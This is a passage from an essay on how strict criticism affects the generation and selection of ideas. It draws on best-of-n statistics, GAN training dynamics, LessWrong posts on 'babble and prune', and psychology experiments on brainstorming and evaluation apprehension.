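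Even a useful filter will usually reject the best idea when it has many to choose from. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the top-scoring idea out of 10 has an even chance of being the best only if ρ, the correlation between score and true quality, is about 0.78. For 100 ideas, ρ must be about 0.91. With 100 ideas and ρ = 0.8, the judge will reject the best idea more often than not but will typically pick one about two standard deviations above average, so a single famous false rejection is weak evidence that a filter is bad.

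### Strict and lenient filters on the same ideas

The formula describes picking one idea, but a forum or journal accepts every idea that meets its standard. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A strict filter passes 20 per cent of the good ideas and 0.1 per cent of the bad ones, so it lets through 2 good ideas and about 1 bad one. A lenient filter passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones, so it lets through 8 good ideas and about 50 bad ones.

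Precision, the share of accepted ideas that are good, is about 67 per cent for the strict filter and 14 per cent for the lenient one. Recall, the share of good ideas that are accepted, is 20 per cent for the strict filter and 80 per cent for the lenient one. Lowering the bar generally raises recall and lowers precision. The two filters here are about equally good at telling good ideas from bad. If scores are normally distributed, the average scores of good and bad ideas are about 2.2 standard deviations apart for the strict filter and 2.5 for the lenient one, so most of the difference in precision and recall comes from where the filters set the bar.

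Someone then has to check the ideas that pass the filter properly, by building the thing, running the experiment or working through the proof. If a good idea is worth V hours of work and each check takes c hours, the strict filter saves a net 2V − 3c hours and the lenient one 8V − 58c. The lenient filter is better when V is more than about nine times c. If a check takes an hour and a good idea saves a month, the lenient filter is better for almost everyone. If a check takes a year, the strict filter is better unless a good idea is worth more than about nine years of work.

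The answer also depends on how many good ideas people need. If one is enough, the checker can stop as soon as they find it, which takes an average of 1.3 checks after the strict filter and 6.6 after the lenient one. The strict filter leaves at least one good idea 89 per cent of the time, and the lenient filter almost always does, so the lenient filter is better only if a good idea is worth more than about fifty checks. If the checker wants more than one good idea but has time for only ten checks, the strict filter delivers 2 good ideas on average, against 1.4 for the lenient one. Someone reading for an evening therefore has good reason to want a stricter forum than a research group with a year.

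Using gates in series can give some of the benefits of both more ideas and better judgement. A quick, lenient gate comes first, and a slower, more accurate one examines what remains. This is the reverse of the writer whose first gate rejects 99 per cent. Demski, who objected to simply lowering the filter, has also argued for graded filters. Someone still has to do the slower checking, and a forum of volunteers may not have enough people for it.

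### Three assumptions

The best-of-n formula assumes that the ideas are independent, but a random walk among linked concepts produces ideas that resemble their neighbours. Girotra and colleagues expected similar ideas to be similar in quality, since they meet the same need or use the same solution. If the qualities of any two ideas in a set have a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect judge choosing from 100 ideas can expect to do only about as well as with 16 independent ones. This is a reason to restart the walk in different places, and to be suspicious of a long list that one person wrote in one sitting.

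The model also assumes that the quality of ideas is normally distributed. That may understate the value of extra ideas in research, where a few results matter far more than the rest. Girotra and colleagues used a more flexible family of distributions, which they found a reasonable fit to data from real organisations. Some members of that family have a long upper tail, so the quality of the best idea grows as a power of the number of ideas instead of levelling off. With a moderately long tail (a shape parameter of 0.25), the centre of the distribution for the best idea moves up by about 3 units of scale for 10 ideas, 9 for 100 and 18 for 1,000. The judge must still recognise the exceptional idea, and a judge who is accurate on ordinary ideas may be much less accurate on exceptional ones.

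The last assumption is that the number of ideas doesn't depend on the filter, which the suppression claim denies. Suppose a forum's criticism becomes more accurate, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8, but also frightens people off, so that 100 ideas become 10. By the formula, the expected quality of the chosen idea hardly changes (1.25σ before and 1.23σ after). If the criticism becomes harsher without becoming more accurate, the same loss of ideas lowers the expected quality from 1.25σ to 0.77σ. The loss in quality would be smaller if people held back mainly their weakest ideas, but to do that they would have to judge their own ideas well. When Girotra and colleagues had groups rank the ideas they had just produced, the rankings correlated less than 0.2 with independent ratings.

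## How strict criticism could reduce the number of ideas proposed

A group does much worse if it loses nine ideas in ten, but the best-of-n formula doesn't explain why criticism would reduce the number of ideas proposed. Writers on LessWrong have described three ways this could happen. People may learn nothing from a filter that rejects everything they produce. They may keep an idea to themselves because they expect readers to judge it harshly. Or they may voice a half-formed idea, meet objections too soon and drop it. Any of these could happen without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

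### Learning from rejection

The commenter who described babble as trained pattern matching also warned that if a person's generator learns from whatever the filter accepts, a filter that accepts almost nothing leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, reading and listening to other people makes the filter stricter, which widens the gap between filter and generator. He had spent a year relaxing his filter in conversation, and thought his talk had improved enough to restore it. He found writing harder to fix, because someone who is too picky in conversation notices that they are saying nothing, whereas a writer can wait an hour for an acceptable sentence.

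Information theory limits how much an author can learn from a strict filter. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and only when yes and no are equally likely. If a filter accepts one idea in 100, its verdicts carry about 0.08 bits each on average, so an author would need about twelve of them to learn as much as from one verdict by a filter that accepts half of all ideas. A filter that accepts 99 ideas in 100 is just as uninformative. A grade on a five-point scale carries about 2.3 bits if all five grades are equally common. An inaccurate judge gives the author less information than these figures suggest, since part of each verdict is noise.

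Several readers compared babble and prune to a generative adversarial network (GAN), and alkjash wrote in *More Babble* that two people had independently suggested the comparison to him. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator is shown real photographs mixed with generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to catch more fakes and the generator to get more fakes past it. A commenter under *Babble* pointed out that pruning happens twice, once when the discriminator learns to spot an error and again when the generator learns not to make it. The commenter also noted that a GAN can fail in the way an overcritical person does. If the discriminator recognises every generated image as a fake, the generator gets no information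 about which of its images were better.

Arjovsky and Bottou had worked out the mathematics of this failure a year earlier, in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). They reported that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better, although in theory one should train the discriminator as well as possible before using it to improve the generator. The generator learns from the gradient, which is the rate at which the discriminator's score would change if the images changed slightly. Real and generated images each fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, and these regions overlap very little, just as two sheets of paper in a room usually meet along a line at most. A perfect discriminator can therefore score every real image 1 and every fake 0. Its score is then flat around almost every fake, so small changes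 to those images don't raise it.

Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the gradient must shrink as an imperfect discriminator approaches the perfect one. Under their conditions, the gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where ε measures how far the discriminator is from perfect and M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's settings. If M is 1, the gradient is below about 0.11 when ε is 0.1 and below about 0.001 when ε is 0.001. They also froze a generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 rounds, even when the generator's images already looked remarkably good. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), a tutorial that reproduces these results, shows the gradient falling by up to a factor of 100,000 within 4,000 rounds. It also describes the opposite problem, where a bad discriminator gives the generator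 inaccurate feedback.

The perfect discriminator makes no false rejections, but its scores are useless for training because it gives a nearly convincing image and a blank smear the same score. Arjovsky and Bottou therefore looked for a "softer measure" that would reflect how far the generated images are from the real ones. Google also advises developers to change how training calculates the score, for example by using a measure called Wasserstein loss. This suggests that a human critic could reject every proposal and still teach their authors something, provided the critic told them which proposals came closest.

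Another commenter found the comparison forced, since a GAN resembles babble and prune only in having one part that proposes and another that evaluates. This commenter preferred two other systems as comparisons. In a chatbot from MILA, a research institute in Montreal, several models propose replies and a separate policy picks one. In AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, one network suggests moves and a search procedure evaluates them. Both systems evaluate candidates every time they run, as alkjash's writer does, whereas a GAN usually uses its discriminator only in training. The chatbot and AlphaGo are therefore better models of choosing a word, while the GAN is a better model of how years of filtering change what comes to mind. Even then, the GAN is an incomplete model, because its generator learns only through the discriminator, whereas people also imitate what they read and ask critics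 for their reasons. The vanishing gradient shows that, under one method of training, a very accurate discriminator can give the generator too little information to improve. It doesn't show how often strict criticism has a similar effect on people.

Criticism that teaches an author little need not reduce the number of ideas they propose, since they may go on making the same mistakes for years. Their later ideas should, however, be worse than if they had learned from the criticism. To test this, a researcher could reject the same share of two groups' ideas and explain the rejections to only one group. If both groups improved equally, or if the group without explanations caught up as soon as the rejections stopped, learning from the explanations would have little effect on the quality of ideas.

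### Anticipating an audience

In his 2020 post, Demski described what he called the "new twitter account problem". He starts a new Twitter account with almost no followers and, feeling no pressure, posts whatever he thinks of. Then people begin to follow, like and share, which encourages him to post more. As the audience grows, he feels that something is at stake and that he has to do his best. He writes some good tweets, but fewer and fewer of them. Eventually he opens a second account for his "worse thoughts". It gradually becomes his main account and the same thing happens, so he needs a third and then a fourth.

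Demski thought the original LessWrong had gone through the same cycle. Its front page became so good that people no longer felt able to post there. The site then introduced the "discussion post", and much of the activity moved to the Discussion section. In time people felt they needed something good even for Discussion, so users created Open Threads within it, where the bar was lower. Demski had heard that other platforms also kept adding places for raw thoughts as the older ones became respectable.

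In the Twitter story, the author holds back although nobody criticises anything, because approval has given him something to lose. A forum could therefore reduce its members' output by praising their best work. A simple model shows how this could happen even if readers never become harsher. Suppose a good post earns the author one unit of credit from each reader, a bad post loses him four, and he gets ten units of enjoyment from posting anything at all. The possible gains and losses of credit grow with the audience, but the enjoyment does not. With two readers, he gains on average from posting any thought. With ten readers, a post is worthwhile only if its chance of being good is above 60 per cent, and with 100 readers the chance must be above 78 per cent.

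The model depends on blame outweighing credit. A commenter on Gordon Seidoh Worley's LessWrong essay *Say Wrong Things* (2019) claimed that it usually does, because people judge someone who says a wrong thing more harshly than someone who says nothing. The essay argues that trying to be less wrong can turn into trying to look less wrong, which people can do by making fewer claims, making vaguer ones or hiding the ones they are least sure of. Worley thought better calibration, matching stated confidence to how often one is right, would correct the first two. He was more worried about hiding claims, because it is a social habit that brings a reputation for being right.

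Suppose a person has ten beliefs that are each 90 per cent likely to be true and ten that are each 10 per cent likely. Someone who publishes only the first ten will be right about nine times in ten. Someone who publishes all twenty will be right only half the time, but readers will probably hear one more true idea, and Worley thought that such unlikely ideas are sometimes spectacularly right. He suspected that most people hold back out of fear, and his advice included "more babble less prune". One commenter replied that many people are already overconfident and ramble too much, so fear of being wrong may be a useful counterweight. Another agreed that some of their own reluctance was fear, but added that readers may not discount a claim marked as uncertain, and that writing a theory down makes its author more likely to look for confirmation.

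Expecting criticism can also reduce the number of ideas proposed by prompting extra checking. Wentworth wrote in *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021) that people who write for a forum with a high bar often draft a good idea, realise they aren't sure it is true, go looking for evidence and never publish. He advised authors to explain why they currently believe the idea instead of searching for citations to justify it. Authors who never publish may have taken on more work than the idea was worth, and aren't necessarily afraid of anyone.

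Psychologists call holding back for fear of judgement "evaluation apprehension", and have measured it in the laboratory. Demski's stories are harder to interpret because he gives no counts of posts. Authors may post a lot from a new account because they have saved up thoughts, then slow down when these run out. In the comments on his post, Demski described a book by a writer who tried to raise her output. She wrote more words per hour, then more per day, then as many as possible in a month. Each time she wrote less afterwards, and the last attempt left her unable to write for several months. If an author's supply of material sets the limit, a new account affects only the timing of the writing. People who moved to LessWrong sections with a lower bar also did not necessarily post less in total.

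Researchers could test whether an audience's expectations stop authors from posting by studying authors who had gone quiet and then began writing anonymously for strangers from new accounts. If these authors post no more than before, those expectations are unlikely to be what stopped them. If they post more, researchers would still have to check whether the increase lasts beyond the first weeks.

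### Criticising an idea too early

*Butterfly Ideas* (2022), by the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, describes how criticism can make people abandon ideas they have already voiced. She compares telling certain friends an early idea to showing someone a butterfly to demonstrate flight. The friend crushes it and then offers the body as proof that butterflies can't fly. She enjoys intellectual combat with these friends and objects only to its timing. A person voices an idea before they can defend it, the listener tests that version as though it were final, and the person gives up before producing a better one. The listener's objections may all be correct about the version they heard, but they lead to the false rejection of the later version.

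One of her examples is criticism itself. At a start-up where she worked, employees used the keyword "FUD" (fear, uncertainty, doubt) to mean that they had a vague worry and wanted to discuss it without having to justify it. This led them to raise problems earlier, including some that required major changes and some that arose only because a colleague lacked information. Requiring a full argument for every objection would have suppressed these worries, so a harsh culture can discourage criticisms as well as proposals.

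Another example is her own essay *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime*, which began as a much less defensible idea with a worse explanation. She discussed it in public at that stage, which led to unproductive yelling and made it harder for her to think. Later, when the idea was ready, an argument with Wentworth improved it. Since the idea still became an essay, this is evidence that early attacks can hinder an author, but not that they cause ideas to be abandoned.

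She also described a case in which she was the one crushing an idea. A friend had an idea that, if true, would have required Elizabeth to do something costly, and she began arguing against it. The friend snapped at her to stop ruining their dreams, so she relented, and they talked at length about the friend's goals and how the friend read the evidence. A week later her objections proved right and they dropped the plan. She had learned what the friend wanted and what might appeal to them in future, even though the gentler treatment hadn't rescued a good idea. She thought this was worth the trouble only because they were very close. With anyone else, she wrote, wishing them luck and getting on with her day would have been perfectly virtuous.

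She almost never discusses such ideas on the public internet, where people often read inattentively and answer a simplified version of what she wrote. She therefore publishes the most defensible part of what she thinks. Expecting damage has the same effect as the damage itself, and readers of her blog would see no sign of either.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post discussed whether a group could do better. One proposed an online group for nurturing ideas. Someone replying doubted that general groups could match a conversation, because people who aren't paying full attention are bad at nurturing ideas and groups invite people to respond without it. Another commenter thought that serious groups pay closer attention, and cited the physicist Richard Feynman's account of a Manhattan Project committee choosing a way to separate uranium. Each member raised a new consideration, nobody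 repeated himself, and at the end the chairman judged Arthur Compton's argument the best. Feynman was astonished by their attention. But the committee was deciding between methods, and its members were eminent physicists working to a wartime deadline, so the anecdote is better evidence that a group can prune well than that it can nurture a vague idea.

If early criticism does no lasting damage, authors who hear objections on the first day should finish ideas as often as authors whose friends wait a month to object, and the finished ideas should be as good. The comparison would also have to count the time that early objections save, since an author who hears on the first day that an idea is hopeless can spend the month on another one.

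### Labels, separate places and requests

The most common remedy on LessWrong is an "epistemic status" label. Alkjash ended his sequence by asking writers to use these labels sparingly. He thought that readers lose interest when they see them, and that they are "10% about epistemic and 90% about status". He wanted people to assume by default that any piece of writing only approximates what its author means, and to leave arguments about certainty to the comments.

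Demski found it ironic that a sequence in praise of babble ended this way. In conversation, he wrote, people protect themselves with phrases such as "This is a dumb question, but", so they still get credit if the idea is good and less blame if it is bad. An unpolished long post gets less of this protection because readers know its author had time to think, but a label can provide it. In the model above, a label that reduced the loss from a bad post from four units to one would lower the bar for an author with 100 readers from 78 per cent to 45 per cent.

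Demski thought labelling individual posts was much better than trying to keep up a general norm that everything on the site is raw thought. He argued from the history of LessWrong, where each section with a low bar for posts lost it once good work appeared there. A label applies to only one post, so other people's good posts don't weaken it. Alkjash replied that he mostly agreed and that his mind was "definitely changed". He compared the dispute to the one between telling people to take responsibility for themselves and blaming society for their situation, and he signed off with "[epistemic status: raw thoughts]". Alkjash's worry about readers is still partly justified, because if every author labels every post as uncertain, readers can't use the label to decide which posts to judge less strictly.

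The label "butterfly idea" also protects the listener. Elizabeth's friends can help her explore an idea without seeming to agree with it, and can agree without committing themselves to act. Sometimes the speaker announces the label first, sometimes the speaker protests halfway through, and sometimes the listener notices the speaker's expression and apologises. Only the announcement works in a written post. A commenter under *Butterfly Ideas* suggested a more exact request for someone working on a proof. The writer says up front that a property doesn't hold in every case and asks the reader to point out cases where it does. The reader can then be as critical as usual while helping with the part the writer needs.

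Separate places can be private as well as public. Hoffman, in *Be secretly wrong* (2016), advised people who can't yet bear to be wrong in public to discuss a book with one trusted friend, start a secret blog or just take notes. A secret blog never gains an audience, so it avoids the new-account cycle, but nobody corrects its mistakes. Worley warned against planning to make unlikely claims only to oneself, because he thought people who do this tend to fool themselves. Hoffman treated secrecy as a first step for people who would otherwise have no opinions at all. He said going public is better as soon as they can stand it, because they learn faster and get help.

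### Improving babble without reducing prune

Demski objected mainly to the aim of these remedies, arguing that improving babble doesn't mean reducing prune. He wanted people to aspire to higher and higher standards, and thought that if holding oneself to a high standard leads to saying too little, the fault lies in one's idea of a standard. People tend to reason in terms of guilt, which makes a wrong action seem worse than a wrong failure to act. He quoted Nate Soares, another LessWrong writer, who suggested asking what the best action one can find is, rather than whether an action is right. There is always a best action one can find, so asking for it doesn't lead to paralysis.

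Demski therefore proposed a filter whose strictness a person can adjust by degrees to suit the occasion. Art students similarly learn to work to several standards by spending a very long time on one drawing and a very short time on others. The filter should also give specific feedback, such as that a part is "mismatched" and not just bad, which the generator can use without stopping. Demski included deliberate silliness among his tools as well. He recalled an exercise from *Impro* in which people point at things and call them by the wrong names, and said a friend had reported dramatic results from it. But he also noted that the cartoonist Allie Brosh, who once experimented with posting while drunk, wrote less afterwards.

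Alkjash conceded the general point, but not in his own case. Demski also partly conceded. When Adam Shimi said that his own problem had been too little filtering, Demski admitted that he had assumed most people need more babble.

The graded filter helps most with learning, for the same reason that a measure of distance helps a GAN. It should also do less damage to an early idea, since an author who learns which part fails can fix it. It helps much less with the anticipation of criticism. An author who posts in public may dread a precise, well-argued list of faults more than a curt dismissal, because other readers are more likely to believe the list.

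## What experiments on brainstorming and criticism have found

Sixty years before alkjash wrote about babble, psychologists began measuring how groups affect the number of ideas people produce. Most of their experiments concern brainstorming, which Alex Osborn, a partner at the New York advertising agency BBDO, developed in the late 1940s and promoted in his book *Applied Imagination* (1953). *The value of a good brainstorm* (Innovation Origins) quotes the rules from an earlier book, published in 1948. Group members should withhold criticism "until the next day", welcome wild ideas, produce as many ideas as they can, and combine and improve one another's suggestions.

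Osborn wanted people to postpone criticism until the next day, which makes brainstorming a form of babble and prune. *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes his remark that creativity is "so delicate a flower" that discouragement often nips it in the bud. He also claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group that follows the rules as alone. If he was right, such groups should produce more ideas than the same people working separately, a ban on criticism should raise the number further, and people with more ideas to choose from should end up with better ones.

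### Groups against the same people alone

In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim about groups. Twelve groups of four men and 48 men working alone brainstormed on the same three problems, all following Osborn's rules. The researchers then randomly divided the 48 men into twelve "nominal groups" of four, pooled each group's ideas, and counted repeated ideas once. A nominal group's total is what four people should produce if working together neither helps nor hinders them. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. They also had more ideas that no other group had thought of, and scored higher on three measures that weighted ideas by quality.

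*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. In one of the 18, *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963) gave problems to 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four.

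These experiments refute Osborn's claim about groups, but they don't test his rule about criticism, because the people working alone and the people in groups both followed it. Diehl and Stroebe considered three explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas even when nobody criticises. Group members might hold back for fear of what the others think (evaluation apprehension), leave the work to others (free riding), or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish speaking (production blocking).

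To isolate the effect of blocking, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 psychology students at the University of Tübingen how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some worked in ordinary groups of four and some alone. Others were also in groups of four but sat in separate rooms, each with a panel of four lights that showed when any member was speaking. In two of the three conditions with lights, students could speak only when all the lights were off, and in one of those two they could also hear the others. In the third, they could ignore the lights and speak whenever they liked.

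| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for turns, hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for turns, hearing nothing | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Working alone | 106.0 |

Having to wait for a turn to speak roughly halved the number of ideas, whether or not the other members could hear them. Students in the third condition couldn't hear one another, so neither fear of the others' opinions nor distracting discussion explains their loss. Lack of time doesn't explain it either, because talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can't develop new ideas while keeping a few in memory until their turn, or that people in a group feel less obliged to fill the silence. *Beyond productivity loss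 in brainstorming groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research by Stroebe and two colleagues, also treats blocking as the major cause.

The best-known finding about brainstorming therefore has little bearing on the suppression claim. Forum members write alone, without waiting for a turn, and pool the results, so they are more like a nominal group than a meeting. Blocking does matter in a seminar or a research group's weekly discussion, where one person's long objection, however polite, can make the others lose their ideas.

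### Expecting a judge

Diehl and Stroebe also directly tested evaluation apprehension, which is what writers on LessWrong describe when they worry about their readers. They had 36 male psychology students brainstorm aloud, each alone in a small room, for 15 minutes on each of two topics. They told some students that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas for quality and originality. They showed others a video camera and said that lecturers would use the recording in social psychology classes. They told the rest nothing about an audience.

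Students with no audience produced an average of about 46 ideas per topic across the experiment's four topics. Those who expected judges and those who expected fellow students each averaged about 26, although no one had criticised them or reacted to them. In a questionnaire afterwards, they reported feeling no less at ease than the students with no audience, so people may cut their output by nearly half without noticing any discomfort.

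Diehl and Stroebe had expected the prospect of an audience to have a strong effect only on politically awkward topics. Two of the topics required students to argue for something they and their friends opposed, such as reducing the number of foreign workers. The other two were harmless, such as improving television entertainment. Expecting an audience lowered output on both kinds of topic, with no sign of a larger drop on the awkward ones.

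This experiment measured only the number of ideas. Diehl and Stroebe had stopped rating quality after an earlier experiment in which the number of good ideas correlated closely with the total (0.82). The results therefore don't show whether the anxious students kept back their worst ideas, their best or a random selection. If the selection was random and the ideas were independent, the best-of-n formula implies that going from 46 ideas to 26 lowers the expected quality of the best one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss would be smaller if the students kept back mostly weak ideas, and larger if they kept back the strange ones.

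Being watched can also raise output. In the earlier experiment, a test of free riding, 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 brainstormed about relations between Germans and foreign workers. Half were told that the experimenters would compare each boy's output with another individual's, and half that they would compare only pooled totals. Expecting a personal comparison raised output from 65 ideas to 84 in nominal groups and from 24 to 32 in real ones. Diehl and Stroebe explained the difference from the later experiment by what participants thought the observers wanted. They argued that the brainstorming rules asked for quantity, so a personal count encouraged more ideas, whereas the judges and classmates in the later experiment made people think about quality.

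A third experiment, with 64 students, combined the two kinds of instruction. When the students expected a personal comparison, the prospect of judges lowered output from 102 ideas to 66 in nominal groups and from 52.5 to 40 in real groups. When they expected only pooled totals, the prospect of judges made almost no difference (82 against 78, and 34.5 against 36). This suggests that people fear judgement when their own names are attached to their ideas, and that a group or a pseudonym may protect them. But each average comes from only two sets of four people, too few for Diehl and Stroebe to establish whether the fear of judges affects groups less than individuals.

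Other researchers had mixed results. In 1980, Maginn and Harris told people brainstorming alone that three judges were listening behind a mirror, and found no significant effect. Diehl and Stroebe suspected the topics were too harmless (one asked what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb), but their own experiment then found a large effect on harmless topics, so the conflict remains. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis, tested 171 psychology students in groups of three, where each could share the blame for a bad idea. It found that blocking significantly reduced the number of ideas, but outside evaluation did not.

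The audience's expertise may also matter. In a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, groups whose members were each told that everyone else had experience of groups like theirs produced the fewest ideas and reported the most reluctance to speak. Groups told nothing of the kind produced the most ideas. Diehl and Stroebe suggested another explanation, that people among experts think their own contributions aren't needed. A newcomer who stays quiet among alignment researchers could be frightened or could assume that someone else has already had the thought, and gentler criticism would help only with the fear.

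Some evidence also suggests that the mere presence of other people lowers output. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, by the blogger nishio, summarises a 1991 meta-analysis in which Mullen, Johnson and Salas combined the results of many such experiments. According to that summary, real groups fell further behind people who had worked in separate rooms than behind people who had sat together without interacting. Blocking can't explain why sitting together in silence lowers output, but fear of judgement or simple distraction could.

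### Telling groups to criticise

None of these experiments compared groups that criticise with groups that don't, but Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues came close in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). They asked groups of five students to find ways to reduce traffic congestion. In each group, four members talked for 20 minutes while the fifth wrote down the ideas. The study included 52 groups of women at Berkeley and 39 groups, mostly of women, in Paris.

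All the groups were told to find as many good solutions as possible, and a third of them were told nothing more. The brainstorming groups were also told that freewheeling was welcome, that producing many solutions was the best way to get good ones, and that they should not criticise anyone's ideas. The debate groups got the same encouragement to freewheel, but their last instruction was to debate and even criticise each other's ideas.

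| Instructions | Ideas per group, United States | Ideas per group, France |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Brainstorm without criticism | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Brainstorm with debate and criticism | 24.8 | 21.0 |

In both countries, the debate groups produced significantly more ideas than the groups that heard only the task. They did not produce significantly more than the groups told not to criticise, even with the two countries combined. The debate groups scored significantly higher than those groups only on a broader measure, which added a quarter of the group's total to the number of ideas each person wrote down afterwards. The statistical test for that measure treated each person as a separate observation, although the four members of a group shared the same group total, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

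The safest conclusion is that inviting criticism did not reduce the number of ideas, contrary to what Osborn's rule predicts. The evidence that criticism helped is weaker, because the debate groups were also encouraged to freewheel, and that could explain their advantage over the groups given only the task. Nemeth and colleagues compared instructions and did not report how much criticism the groups voiced. They also did not rate the ideas for quality, so they had no measure of how good the best idea or a chosen idea was.

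Their questionnaire is nonetheless one of the few attempts to count the ideas people kept to themselves. After each session, participants wrote down solutions they had thought of but not mentioned. In the United States, people in the debate groups listed more of these than people given only the task. They may have kept quiet for fear of criticism, or they may simply have thought of more. In France, the debate groups didn't differ from the others, but people in the brainstorming groups listed fewer unspoken ideas than those given only the task. This French result is the experiment's best evidence that banning criticism helps people speak up, but the American data don't show the same effect.

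Nemeth and colleagues offered several explanations of why debate might help. An explicit invitation to criticise may make criticism less personal, and so less frightening. Doing something normally impolite may be liberating. They preferred the view that disagreement makes people think about a problem from more sides, and cited earlier work in which a sincere dissenter prompted more original thought than someone playing devil's advocate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the one about fear involves suppression.

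### Allies and rivals

Curhan, who studies negotiation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), read about such findings in *The New Yorker* and didn't believe them. He and two colleagues ran a larger test on people with something at stake. *Cooperative Criticism* (Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, 2021) reports on 100 brainstorming sessions about MIT's controversial plans to expand into Kendall Square, a neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants came from the university and the surrounding community. Facilitators told half the groups not to criticise ideas and the other half to feel free to.

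The experimenters also told half the groups that the planning committee would receive all their ideas, whatever their merit, and told the others to pick one idea for the committee to put above the rest. They regarded the first setting as cooperative and the second as competitive. Walsh reports the results in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* In the cooperative setting, groups that could criticise produced 16 per cent more ideas than those that couldn't, and outside judges rated their ideas 17 per cent more creative. In the competitive setting, groups that could criticise produced 16 per cent fewer ideas, which the judges rated 23 per cent less creative.

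The change in creativity probably matters more than the change in number. If average quality stays the same, a group that goes from 20 ideas to 23, a rise of about 15 per cent, can expect its best idea to improve by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The ratings suggest that quality differed. However, they cover the ideas a group produced, and the published summaries don't report whether the single idea that the competitive groups chose was better or worse.

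Apart from rivalry, the competitive groups also differed from the cooperative ones in having to choose a single idea. Criticism can't exclude an idea when every idea goes to the committee, but it may decide whose idea wins when only one can. Criticism may therefore have done harm because it affected which idea was chosen. If so, any filter that selects among ideas would discourage people, however friendly they were.

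A laboratory experiment on wage bargaining suggests that the effect of criticism depends on whether it comes from a rival. In Curhan's own account for MIT Sloan Management Review, each participant played a union member and always received the same criticism, "That idea doesn't make any sense." When the remark came from a fellow union member, participants took it as a request to explain and became more creative. When it came from someone playing management, they took it as an insult and became less creative.

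The critic used the same sentence for every idea, so the criticism had no accuracy in the sense used above, and participants can't have benefited by learning which ideas to drop. The benefit must have come from effort or a fresh look at the problem, and the harm from how participants interpreted the critic's motive. Curhan and his colleagues attribute the harm to conflict within the group. That is close to what LessWrong's writers fear, since people who see their critics as opponents may start to edit themselves. The result also suggests that two members of one forum may describe the same comments so differently because they interpret the commenter's motive differently.

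### Judging while generating

Osborn left a night between having ideas and judging them, and Van Nostrand also worries about judging butterfly ideas too early. In *Collective Engagement in Creative Tasks*, Harvey and Kou (2013) studied how four groups in the United States combined generating and evaluating ideas while preparing healthcare policy recommendations for a federal agency. Sometimes a group produced ideas without evaluating them, as Osborn advised. At other times members raised one idea and evaluated it straight away, or evaluated several together. They also returned to several ideas and compared them with the group's goals.

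Two of the groups began by evaluating a small set of ideas, and Harvey and Kou were surprised that this did not make the groups less creative. They concluded that evaluating ideas can also generate new ones, because it makes members work on each other's suggestions. Social Science Space's *Two Creative Minds Can Be Better Than One* (2013) quotes their view that evaluation is "the point at which the process becomes collective".

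This evidence covers both early criticism and finished recommendations, which most laboratory studies don't. But the four groups chose their own way of working, so it can't show how they would have done under Osborn's rule. It does show that an idea can survive early judgement. Gabora's picture of a thinker who hones one vague idea fits these groups better than alkjash's two steps do. Unlike Van Nostrand and her friends, the policy groups had a shared brief to compare rough ideas against, and they had to produce something together at the end.

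In a 2010 experiment on people generating ideas individually, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe found that evaluating ideas before the final choice helped people select slightly better ones.

### More ideas and better choices

Osborn assumed that quantity breeds quality. In *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups*, a review for managers and teachers, Thompson (2003) agrees that it often does. The experiment on schoolboys supports this for the number of good ideas. The experimenters called an idea good if it got the top mark for originality or feasibility and at least the second-highest mark for the other. Among the boys who expected a personal comparison, nominal groups had 13.3 good ideas on average and real groups had 3.0. The average quality of the ideas was about the same, so the nominal groups had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas overall.

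A group that has generated a good idea must still select it. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) had real and nominal groups both generate ideas and select the best. Half the groups did the two tasks one after the other, and half did them together. The nominal groups generated more ideas, and more original ones, but did not make better choices. In *After the brainstorm* (2009), the same researchers concluded from several experiments that people must not only generate creative ideas but also use the right criteria to select them.

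People use fairly consistent criteria to judge ideas. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel found that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Members of the University of Groningen group that did much of this work say the problem is sometimes that people fail to recognise creative ideas that are already there. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, similarly say that people often underestimate how original a truly novel idea is. They asked 181 undergraduates to evaluate marketing campaigns to see whether closer analysis would correct this.

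A group that has to act next week is right to prefer feasible ideas, but when the aim is to find something new, that preference leads to false rejection. Someone who counts only the ideas that survive can't tell whether a community rejected its most original proposals or its members never made them. The two problems need different remedies. If the community is rejecting original proposals, encouraging more babble gives the same readers a longer list from which they will again choose the familiar items.

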